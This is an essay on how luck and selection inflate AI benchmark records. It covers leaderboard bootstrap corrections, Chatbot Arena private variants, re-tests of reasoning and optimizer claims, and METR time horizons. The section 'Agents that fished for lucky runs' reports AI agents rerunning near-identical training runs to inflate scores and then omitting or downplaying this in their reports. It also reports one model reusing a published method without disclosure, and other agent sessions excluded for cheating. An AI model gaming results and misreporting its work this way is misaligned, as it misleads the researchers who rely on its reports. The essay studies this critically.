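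Models tested on the same tasks have correlated errors because some tasks are easy for nearly all of them and others are hard for nearly all of them. Errors that all models share don't affect their ranking. The gap between two models' scores depends only on the tasks that one solves and the other fails. Suppose two models each solve 79% of 500 tasks. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about a third of the tasks, and the gap between their scores would have a standard deviation of 2.6 points from chance alone. If they disagree on only a tenth of the tasks, that standard deviation falls to 1.4 points. Møllersen and Holsbø cite measurements on image-recognition models with an average accuracy of about 76%. Two such models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 63% if their errors had been unrelated.

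They also examined three Kaggle competitions. For each, they ran simulations that capped true performance and looked for a cap at which the average simulated top score matched the real one.

- In a contest to predict obesity, with 3,498 teams and 13,840 test cases, the winner scored 91.2%. The estimated ceiling was 90.6%, and about a third of the teams had scored above it.
- In a contest to recognise diseases of cassava leaves, the winner scored 91.3%, almost a point ahead of the second team. Luck was an unlikely explanation for such a lead, and the method left the score unchanged.
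- In a contest to detect melanoma, the score was the chance that a program rates a random melanoma as more suspicious than a random harmless lesion. The winner scored 0.949, and the estimated ceiling was 0.898.

The melanoma estimate assumes unrelated errors, so it exaggerates the bias. But the noise was still large, because fewer than 2% of the images showed a melanoma and so the ranking depended on few cases.

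### Resampling the tasks

Xu and colleagues estimate a leaderboard's bias from its task-by-task results. Ideally, they would draw many new sets of tasks from the same source, re-rank the models each time, and see how far the winner's score exceeds its true value. Since new tasks are not available, they use a bootstrap, a method that draws repeatedly from the existing data as if they were the source. In an m-out-of-N bootstrap, each draw contains m tasks, fewer than the N tasks on the leaderboard. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, the procedure is:

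1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats. Each task brings the results of every model with it, which preserves the correlation between their errors.
2. Score the models on this draw and rank them.
3. Take the winner of the draw, and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a test with 268 tasks is noisier than one with 500.

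The result is the amount to subtract from the top score. The same draws give a correction for second place, third place and so on.

An ordinary bootstrap, which would draw 500 tasks each time, makes the differences in step 3 too small when the best models are tied. Equally good models still get different scores by luck, and the bootstrap treats these accidental gaps as real. The model with the luckiest score then wins draws without much further luck. Drawing fewer tasks each time makes the noise in the draws larger than the accidental gaps, so the tied models have more equal chances of winning. A longer benchmark does not help, because the gaps and the noise shrink at the same rate.

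Suppose the models are equally good and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of e. The bootstrap treats the accidental gaps as true differences with a standard deviation of e, and each draw adds noise of e√(N/m). After the rescaling in step 5, the bootstrap finds on average 1/√(1 + m/N) of the real bias. That is 71% for draws of 500 tasks, 81% for draws of 268 and 99% for draws of 12.

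Very small draws make the bootstrap subtract too much, because they also hide real gaps between models. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true scores of 50% and 60% on a 500-task benchmark. The better model nearly always won, so the real bias was less than 0.01 points, but the bootstrap subtracted 0.18 points with draws of 268 tasks and 0.82 points with draws of 41.

### An audit of 14 benchmarks

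The method was applied to results from 14 benchmarks, recorded between August 2024 and April 2026. The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and seven exceeded one point. The table lists seven of the benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether coding agents can fix real faults in open-source software, and Tau2-Bench simulates customer service. LiveBench contains questions in several categories. WildBench contains requests from real users, and a language model grades the answers.

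| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Correction | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2 | 2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2 | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
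| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |

The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks needed the largest corrections. The retail and telecom tests have the same number of tasks and models, but the telecom leader came first in 94% of the draws, so luck played little part in its win.

The last column shows how many models the benchmark cannot clearly separate from the leader. For each model, Xu and colleagues take the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of its draws, and they put models in one tier if all their ranges share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the two entries tied for the lead came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place entry in 26.4%. Thirteen of the 173 entries were in the leading tier. With stricter ranges that cover 99% of the draws, the tier has 29 members. These entries may well differ in quality, but 500 tasks are too few to rank them reliably.

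If all 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified had been equally good and their errors unrelated, the top score would have been almost five points too high. The estimate of 0.90 points is much lower because most entries are far behind the leaders and their errors are correlated. This estimate may be slightly too low. Two entries tied for first, so it averages the corrections for first and second place, and the correction for first place alone is 1.12 points. Smaller draws produce corrections as large as 1.9 points. On all 14 benchmarks, the standard draw size gave the smallest correction of the six sizes tried.

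### Thirteen records in one year

Developers broke the record on SWE-bench Verified 13 times during 2025. The median increase was 0.8 points, or four more solved tasks out of 500. The later leaders' scores were probably inflated by 0.90 points, and seven of the 13 increases were smaller than that. An increase that small is weak evidence that the new leader is better than the old one.

Many of the individual claims to a new record on this benchmark are doubtful, but luck in the choice of tasks cannot explain the rise over the whole year. Each new entry had to beat an old record that was also inflated. The errors don't accumulate from record to record either, because the total rise is the last record minus the first, and only the luck in those two scores affects it. The median increase was 0.8 points, so at least seven of the increases were that large or larger, and the total rise was at least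 5.6 points. That is several times the estimated inflation of any single record.

### How accurate the corrections are

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks randomly in half 200 times. They ranked the models on one half, computed the correction from that half alone, and then measured the chosen models on the other half. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the leader scored 2.38 points higher on the half used to select it than on the other half. After the correction, the average size of the remaining error was 0.73 points.

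The uncorrected error is larger here than in the audit because scores on half as many tasks are noisier. An error of 2.38 points on half a benchmark corresponds to about 1.7 points on the full benchmark when the models are closely matched, and to less when the leader is well ahead. The corrections in the audit average 1.3 points.

The method worked much better on some benchmarks than on others. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut the error from 1.96 to 0.18 points. With only 25 tasks in each half, it left 3.2 of 7.8 points uncorrected on LiveBench's instruction-following questions and subtracted 1.6 points too much on the airline tasks.

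A second check used 100 artificial leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The m-out-of-N bootstrap reduced this bias to 0.21 points and the ordinary bootstrap to 0.46. Shrinkage towards the typical entry reduced it only to 1.10, probably because the many weak entries make scores near the top look more reliable than they are. The typical error for a single leaderboard fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the correction removes most of the average bias but not the luck of a particular set of tasks.

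Adding tasks to a benchmark reduces the bias in the top score, but among closely matched models, halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks. Using the first-place correction of 1.12 points on SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues calculate that a similar benchmark would need about 630 tasks to reduce the expected bias to one point, 2,500 for half a point and 10,000 for a quarter of a point. These figures assume that the competing models stay as closely matched as they are now.

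### Private tests of many variants

The bootstrap needs the losers' results, some of which never appear on a leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. Companies could privately test several variants of a model there and publish only the one they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, the researchers found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Meta tested its 27 shortly before releasing Llama 4, and had 16 more on the site's image leaderboard, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

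To measure what a company gains from this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097 with nine models in between. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 17-point lead over another wins about 52% of the votes between them, and one with a 38-point lead wins about 55%.

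The paper also simulates the gain from testing many variants, but its text is inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

LMArena, which operates the site, rejected much of the criticism. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily, and that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical copies overlap. LMArena calculates that luck adds about 11 points to the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulated gain comes partly from real differences between variants and partly from the limited number of votes. It argues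 that only the second part is an error, because helping developers find better variants is part of a benchmark's job.

This distinction is correct, and it narrows the dispute. The identical copies had uncertainty ranges of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% ranges, the noise in each score had a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would look about 21 points too good. The operator's figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible if the operator assumed more votes per variant. Luck alone adds perhaps 10 to 20 points to the best score of a company that tests dozens of variants. A gain of 100 points would require large real differences in how much voters like the variants.

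If the site adds new votes to the old ones, the bias shrinks only gradually. After 3,000 votes during testing and 2,000 after release, 60% of the original bias would remain in the average. For companies that had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena said it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Calculating the published score from the new votes alone would remove the bias at once.

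The two sides also disagree about whether private testing is fair. Singh and colleagues describe it as an unstated privilege of a few companies. LMArena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test as many variants as the site can handle.

A variant can also win by suiting the voters better without being more capable in general. In April 2025 the site's operator said that Meta had customised the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard to appeal to human voters, and should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison 2025). The site then added the publicly available version. Voters did prefer the customised version's answers, so more votes would not have corrected the error of reading its score as that of the model people could download.

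### Repeated runs, leaked tasks and real work

An AI agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents based on three open models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each configuration. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models to always choose the most likely next word did not remove the variation.

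The leaderboard audit treats each model's recorded answers as fixed. Resampling the tasks still captures some of the variation between runs, because each recorded success or failure depends partly on luck. But one recorded attempt per task isn't enough to separate this noise from the noise due to the choice of tasks. In one configuration, repeated runs of Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Drawing new tasks as well would raise the standard deviation to about 2.1 points, so variation between attempts accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance.

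The audit would also miss a developer who ran an agent ten times and submitted the best run. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in that configuration and reached 65.0% in its best run, so its developer could have gained 1.5 points this way, almost twice the median record increase of 2025.

Averaging several runs reduces this part of the noise, but small differences take many runs to detect. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), calculations by Bjarnason and colleagues imply that detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. Newer models' scores also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and change 32 web applications, repeated its tests three times for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The grades of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 varied by about 0.025 between runs, while the gap between the two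 models was 0.001. Claude Fable 5's grades varied by only 0.004, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

Leaked tasks are a separate problem because the bootstrap counts success on them as ability. A model trained on some of the answers will repeat its success on those tasks in every draw. The leak may even shrink the correction to a large lead, since the method barely adjusts the score of a leader that wins nearly every draw.

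The results also depend on where the tasks come from. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and a model that handles one project's code well may gain on many tasks at once. When Xu and colleagues let tasks from the same project vary together, the first-place correction rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the leading tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. On the telecom tasks, which fall into three groups, the same change raised the correction from 0.18 to 1.05 points. With so few groups, these tests give only a rough idea of how much the grouping matters. Estimating how well an agent would do on a company's own software would require tasks from that software.

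## Whether claimed AI advances survive independent re-tests

A leaderboard correction estimates how much of a winning score is luck, while an independent re-test measures the winner again. The re-test usually differs from the original test in more than luck. Researchers use three main kinds of re-test.

| Re-test | What can shrink the result, apart from luck in the original |
|---|---|
| The same system on new questions | Harder questions, or leaks of the old ones |
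| The same method, rebuilt and compared with an equally well-tuned rival | Poor tuning of the rival in the original comparison |
| The same method in a larger model | A benefit that really depends on size |

Re-testing on new questions isolates the winner's curse if the questions are drawn at random from the same source as the old ones and the old ones never leaked. Re-testing with equal tuning for each method mostly exposes a different error. If a developer tries fifty settings for a new method and only one for its rival, the resulting lead will recur with new questions and new seeds, because the tuned program really is better. But the lead will shrink or vanish if someone tunes the rival as carefully.

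Re-tests at a larger scale are harder to interpret. When researchers test many ideas on small models and pick the best, they favor ideas that happen to suit small models, and these tend to work less well in large ones. This is also a selection effect, but noise is not the cause, because repeating the test on small models would give the same result.

### New questions for old models

The best-known re-test on new data is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Benjamin Recht and colleagues closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images. The models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

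The winner's curse cannot explain drops of that size. The original ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so a typical score has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and even the best of 1,000 equally good models would score only 0.6 points above its true accuracy. The models also kept almost exactly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old images went with more than one point on the new ones. The leaders therefore lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if luck had raised their original scores. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

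Mathematics competitions supply fresh questions for testing language models every year. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested small open models on the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and the 30 from 2025. They ran each test with ten random seeds and gave each model the settings that suited it best. Nearly all the scores were lower on the 2025 problems. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1-Distill, for example, dropped from 52.3% to 39.0%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version dropped from 28.7% to 22.3%.

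Many of the other models are existing models that a team had trained further. The table shows how many percentage points several of them gained over their starting models. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a model for correct answers, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate worked solutions.

| Starting model | Further training | Gain on 2024 problems | Gain on 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
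| R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR (RL) | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | FastCuRL (RL) | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | STILL-3 (RL) | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | LIMR (RL) | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Oat-Zero (RL) | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | OpenThinker (SFT) | 18.2 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | OpenThinker2 (SFT) | 40.7 | 33.7 |

Harder problems shrink gains as well as scores. The small R1-Distill model kept 78% of its score on the harder 2025 problems, so if only difficulty had changed, its RL-trained versions might be expected to keep about 78% of their gains. Across the nine such versions in the study, the average gain fell from 2.6 to 1.8 points, or to 70% of its original size. This is close to the drop expected from difficulty alone, so selection can explain little of the decline.

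LIMR and Oat-Zero kept none of their gains on the newer problems, while their starting model kept 42% of its score, so difficulty doesn't explain the loss. Hochlehnert and colleagues blame overfitting to the older problems, which were public before these teams trained their models. Luck in the choice of problems is another possible cause, and averaging over seeds doesn't remove it. If the difference between two models' success rates varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average gap on a set of 30 problems has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, and the change in that gap between two years has a standard deviation of almost 8. LIMR's lead over its starting model fell by 11 points, so its reversal could be largely luck. LIMR also had the highest 2024 score of the five versions of Qwen2.5-Math 7B, and the winner's curse is largest for top scorers.

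The rankings on the 2024 and 2025 problems were similar in some model families but not in others. Among the ten small R1-Distill models, the top two kept their places, and the rank correlation between the two years was about 0.85. Among the five versions of Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the leader on the 2024 problems came last on the 2025 ones, and the model that had been last tied for first.

### The same questions with new runs

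Hochlehnert and colleagues also re-ran published models on the same questions their developers had used. Because the questions were the same, a drop in score can come only from luck in individual runs or a different set-up, not from luck in the choice of questions. The developers of three models called Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over R1-Distill on several mathematics tests. In the new runs, the models' scores on AIME 2024 and the 40-problem AMC 2023 differed from R1-Distill's by −2.3 to +3.5 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

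Whether luck could have produced the original claim depends on how the developers scored their candidates. The accuracy of the Open-RS models on AIME 2024 varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 6 points. If a team saves ten equally good versions of a model during training, scores each one once and reports the best, the reported score will overstate the model's accuracy by about 9 points on average. If the team averages 32 answers to each problem before choosing, the overstatement falls to 1.6 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues list 32 answers per problem for Open-RS. If the team used such averages throughout, most of the gain that disappeared on re-testing must come from differences in how the two groups ran the tests.

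Such differences can be large on small tests. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, moved accuracy by up to 15 points. When the researchers ran an Open-RS model on five computer clusters, the average scores differed by up to 8 points. Chance alone would produce about half of that spread. Each average covers ten runs and has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the highest of the five should exceed the lowest by about 4.4 points by chance.

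The largest improvements held up best. DeepScaleR was the only RL version of R1-Distill with significant gains across the tests, and the SFT models generally still scored well above their starting model.

### Optimizers against well-tuned rivals

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. AdamW has long been the standard one for language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten newer optimizers whose developers claimed they trained models 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW, most often twice as fast.

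They compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time and kept the best value, cycling through the settings until nothing improved. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data, then extrapolated the best settings to the largest model. The speed-up is the ratio of the amounts of training text two optimizers need to reach the same loss, where loss measures how badly a model predicts text.

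No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Several earlier papers had run AdamW with settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A claimed twofold speed-up could therefore come entirely from comparing against a badly tuned AdamW.

Giving every optimizer the same settings also makes a comparison unfair. The best value for the weight decay setting, for example, is about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing two optimizers before training ends can mislead too, because their loss curves may cross several times late in training.

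Random variation is much too small to produce a twofold speed-up. Some evidence comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* counted a record only if the average loss over eight seeds beat the target of 3.28 by 0.0014, a margin that luck alone would reach about one time in a thousand. This implies a standard deviation of only about 0.0013 between runs. An entry that the contest had accepted at 3,250 steps needed 3,290 to meet this rule, a difference of 1.2%, whereas a twofold speed-up would halve the number of steps.

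Muon, one of the best of the newer optimizers, came out of this contest. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on LessWrong, reports that Muon cut the record training time by 21% in October 2024, a 1.26x speed-up. Wen and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.3x for small models. The contest result probably held up because entrants had a strong incentive to tune the method they were trying to beat.

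Careful re-tests can still disagree about which optimizer is best. In a 2025 benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, two optimizers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason for the disagreement is batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. Semenov and colleagues did their most careful tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. The best optimizer also depended on the amount of training data. Muon was ahead when data were limited, but two others were ahead when data were plentiful.

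### Gains that change with size

Muon's speed-up fell from a factor of about 1.3 in the smallest models to about 1.1 in the model with 1.2 billion parameters, which trained on eight times the usual amount of text for its size. On a log scale, which suits speed-ups because they multiply, fair tuning removes roughly 62% of a claimed factor of 2, the move to a larger model and more data removes 24%, and 14% remains. These shares are approximate because the numbers come from different experiments, but selection on noise accounts for hardly any of the shrinkage.

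Other methods become more useful in larger models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each word. The design might save 10% in a small training run but make a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. A laboratory that chose ideas only by their results in small models would discard such a method, or report a gain far smaller than the method could deliver in large ones.

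The Chinese laboratory Moonshot trained its large model Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, so the method works at production scale, but this doesn't show how much faster it is than AdamW. Measuring the speed-up would require a second full-size run with a well-tuned AdamW, which few companies would pay for.

### Agents that fished for lucky runs

When AI agents do the research, re-testers also have to check how the agents describe their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research institute Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The method came from a recent human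 paper that neither model had seen.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique slowed training considerably. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times and counted only improvements within the task's rules, Sol's share fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

Both models had reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 even noted that one purpose was "to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report referred to the repeated runs only briefly, and Sol's left them out.

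The agents knowingly produced a winner's curse through these reruns, and a fresh run of the final method would remove the resulting inflation. The correction for training time is separate, because rerunning a slow method does not make it faster. The write-ups also overstated how original the techniques were, which further runs would not reveal.

Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the published method without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 also began to rebuild the method but stopped after several failed experiments.

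Other benchmarks test whether agents can improve on published methods. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, February 2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5 the data and code of five conference papers, without the papers' own methods. The agent improved on the supplied starting methods in one of 15 evaluations. *MLS-Bench* has 140 tasks and requires each improvement to carry over to other settings and scales. Agents were far from reliably beating human methods on these tasks, and tuning methods was easier for them than inventing new ones.

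### Agents that gave up too early

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing time. One author from each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as a conference submission. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

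The agents did nearly all the engineering, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. In one project, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the project's main claim no longer held. In the other, a new experiment seemed to overturn the paper's negative finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

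The weakness was the opposite of the winner's curse, because weak experiments lead researchers to miss discoveries instead of exaggerating them. The agents began with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets, and dropped them when they found nothing. One agent tried a few ways of detecting changes in a model's input data and concluded that no such method could work, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

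In one small case of picking the best of several noisy scores, both agents could consult several AI reviewers and gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own review program accepted no drafts in 15 rounds.

Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different control program and saw nearly all the same failures.

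Blind review would have removed the reviewers' possible bias against AI, but its scores are noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the variation in scores was subjective, so their reliability was roughly one half. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many cheap AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also discloses how many papers it submitted.

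### AI-found improvements that held up

Some results produced by AI have passed demanding checks. Prime Intellect had 18 models work on the nanoGPT speedrun for up to about eight days without internet access. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. That improvement of 564 steps is much larger than the difference of about 40 steps between a looser rule and the strict one.

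The result has two smaller weaknesses. First, every record attempt used the same eight seeds, so an agent could gradually adapt its method to them. Eight new seeds would give a cleaner final measurement. Second, Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the one that looked best after a day. The recipe from the best run works, but a typical run by the same model would achieve less. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect does not know whether the improvements would help in larger models.

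Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, went further in testing whether improvements transfer. In this study, partly from Anthropic, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten bad habits, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents proposed 44 to 221 methods for each habit and saw the scores on three to five benchmarks, but not on a further one.

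For each of the ten habits, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. If the methods had no effect on the hidden benchmark, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. The gains also persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, although the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to try on them. A conversational test that was not used to choose any method also supported the result. Luck may well have inflated the winners' visible scores, but it cannot explain the improvement as a whole.

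The comparison with human researchers is weaker. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 people with experience in AI safety, but each person submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it, while the agents had well over 100 attempts at most of the habits. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct contest. They excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent sessions for cheating, which in some cases meant resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

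In an early trial at production scale, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored close to the released model on the same ten habits. The trial did not measure its behavior beyond those habits.

Improvements to computing speed are easier to verify. In January 2026 an AI system called TTT-Discover produced a faster version of a GPU program used by the protein-structure model AlphaFold. It beat the best human versions by more than 15%, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, and the experts who set the task examined it and judged it legitimate. Outsiders have much less evidence to check for OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page technical document on these models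 does not mention that contribution.

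## How much of frontier progress the bias can explain

The winner's curse matters more when the claimed advance is small. A one-point error can account for all of a one-point gain over the previous record, but for very little of a 15-point gain.

### Small leads and large rises

Luck can explain some gaps between models on current benchmarks but not others. *Physics* (2025) tests models on university-level physics problems, and its results now include models from 2026. On 602 test problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4%, GPT-6 Sol 90.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 89.9%, so only three problems separate first place from third. Suppose the three models are equally good and, for any two of them, exactly one is right on 5% of the problems. Luck alone would then put the top scorer about 0.5 points above the average of the three. GPT-6 Astra's lead over that average is 0.3 points, so the scores give little reason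 to prefer any of the three. The weakest model in the table scored 63.8%, about 27 points below GPT-6 Astra, and luck cannot explain a gap that large.

The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose by about 15 points in about a year, or 76 more solved tasks out of 500. Aaron Staley, commenting under tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on LessWrong, put the best score at about 64% in April 2025 and 75% in August. The leaderboard that Xu and colleagues audited, with results from no later than April 2026, had a top score of 79.2%.

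If the newer score were inflated by the audit's estimated bias of 0.9 points and the older score had no bias, luck would account for 6% of the rise. With the audit's largest estimate, 1.9 points, it would account for 13%. The real share is probably smaller, because the older score was probably inflated too.

Luck could not have produced the whole rise either. Even if the successes of two equally good models were unrelated, the gap between their scores would have a standard deviation of only about 2.9 points. A 15-point gap is five times as large, and the best of 173 equally good entries would have well under a one in 10,000 chance of achieving it. This rules out only luck in the choice of tasks, so leaked tasks and better-tuned harnesses could still explain part of the rise.

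### What a time horizon measures

Percentage scores stop being informative once models approach 100%, so researchers who study long-run trends often use time horizons instead. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has people and AI models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

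chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest.

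*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

The horizon of any single model is much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR had few very long tasks at the time, and partly because the model's fitted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. An analysis of the method by METR (2026) implies that Opus 4.6 had an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to about 1 hour 10 minutes. On the fitted curve, its chance is about 70% at three hours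 and about 30% at 48 hours. With a curve this flat, overstating the success rate on long tasks by five percentage points makes the estimated horizon about 1.4 times as long.

### A constant error and a growing one

If every measured horizon were 1.5 times its true value, the overstatement would equal 0.58 doublings (2^0.58 ≈ 1.5), or about 2.1 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. Models would reach any given horizon about two months later than measured. The growth rate would be the same, because multiplying every horizon by 1.5 doesn't change the ratio between one year's horizon and the next.

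If the inflation grows over time, part of the measured growth is not real. At the measured rate, there were 5.6 doublings in the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026. If inflation rose from nothing to 1.5-fold over that period, it accounted for about 0.6 of those doublings, leaving about 5.0 real ones and a true doubling time of 4.0 months. The table gives the same calculation for larger errors.

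| Inflation factor | Delay in dates if it is constant | True doubling time if it grew from nothing over 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.1 months | 4.0 months |
| 2.3 | 4.3 months | 4.6 months |
| 5 | 8.4 months | 6.2 months |
| 10 | 12.0 months | 9.0 months |

For the true doubling time to be twice the measured one, inflation would have to have grown about sevenfold in those 20 months.

The bias can explain a larger share of an apparent acceleration than of progress itself. Suppose the measured doubling time was 7.2 months until a year ago and has been 3.6 months since. That is 3.3 doublings in the past year, compared with 1.7 at the old pace. If 1.5-fold inflation arose during that year, it accounts for 18% of the year's growth but 35% of the apparent acceleration.

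*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

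### Whether the inflation is growing

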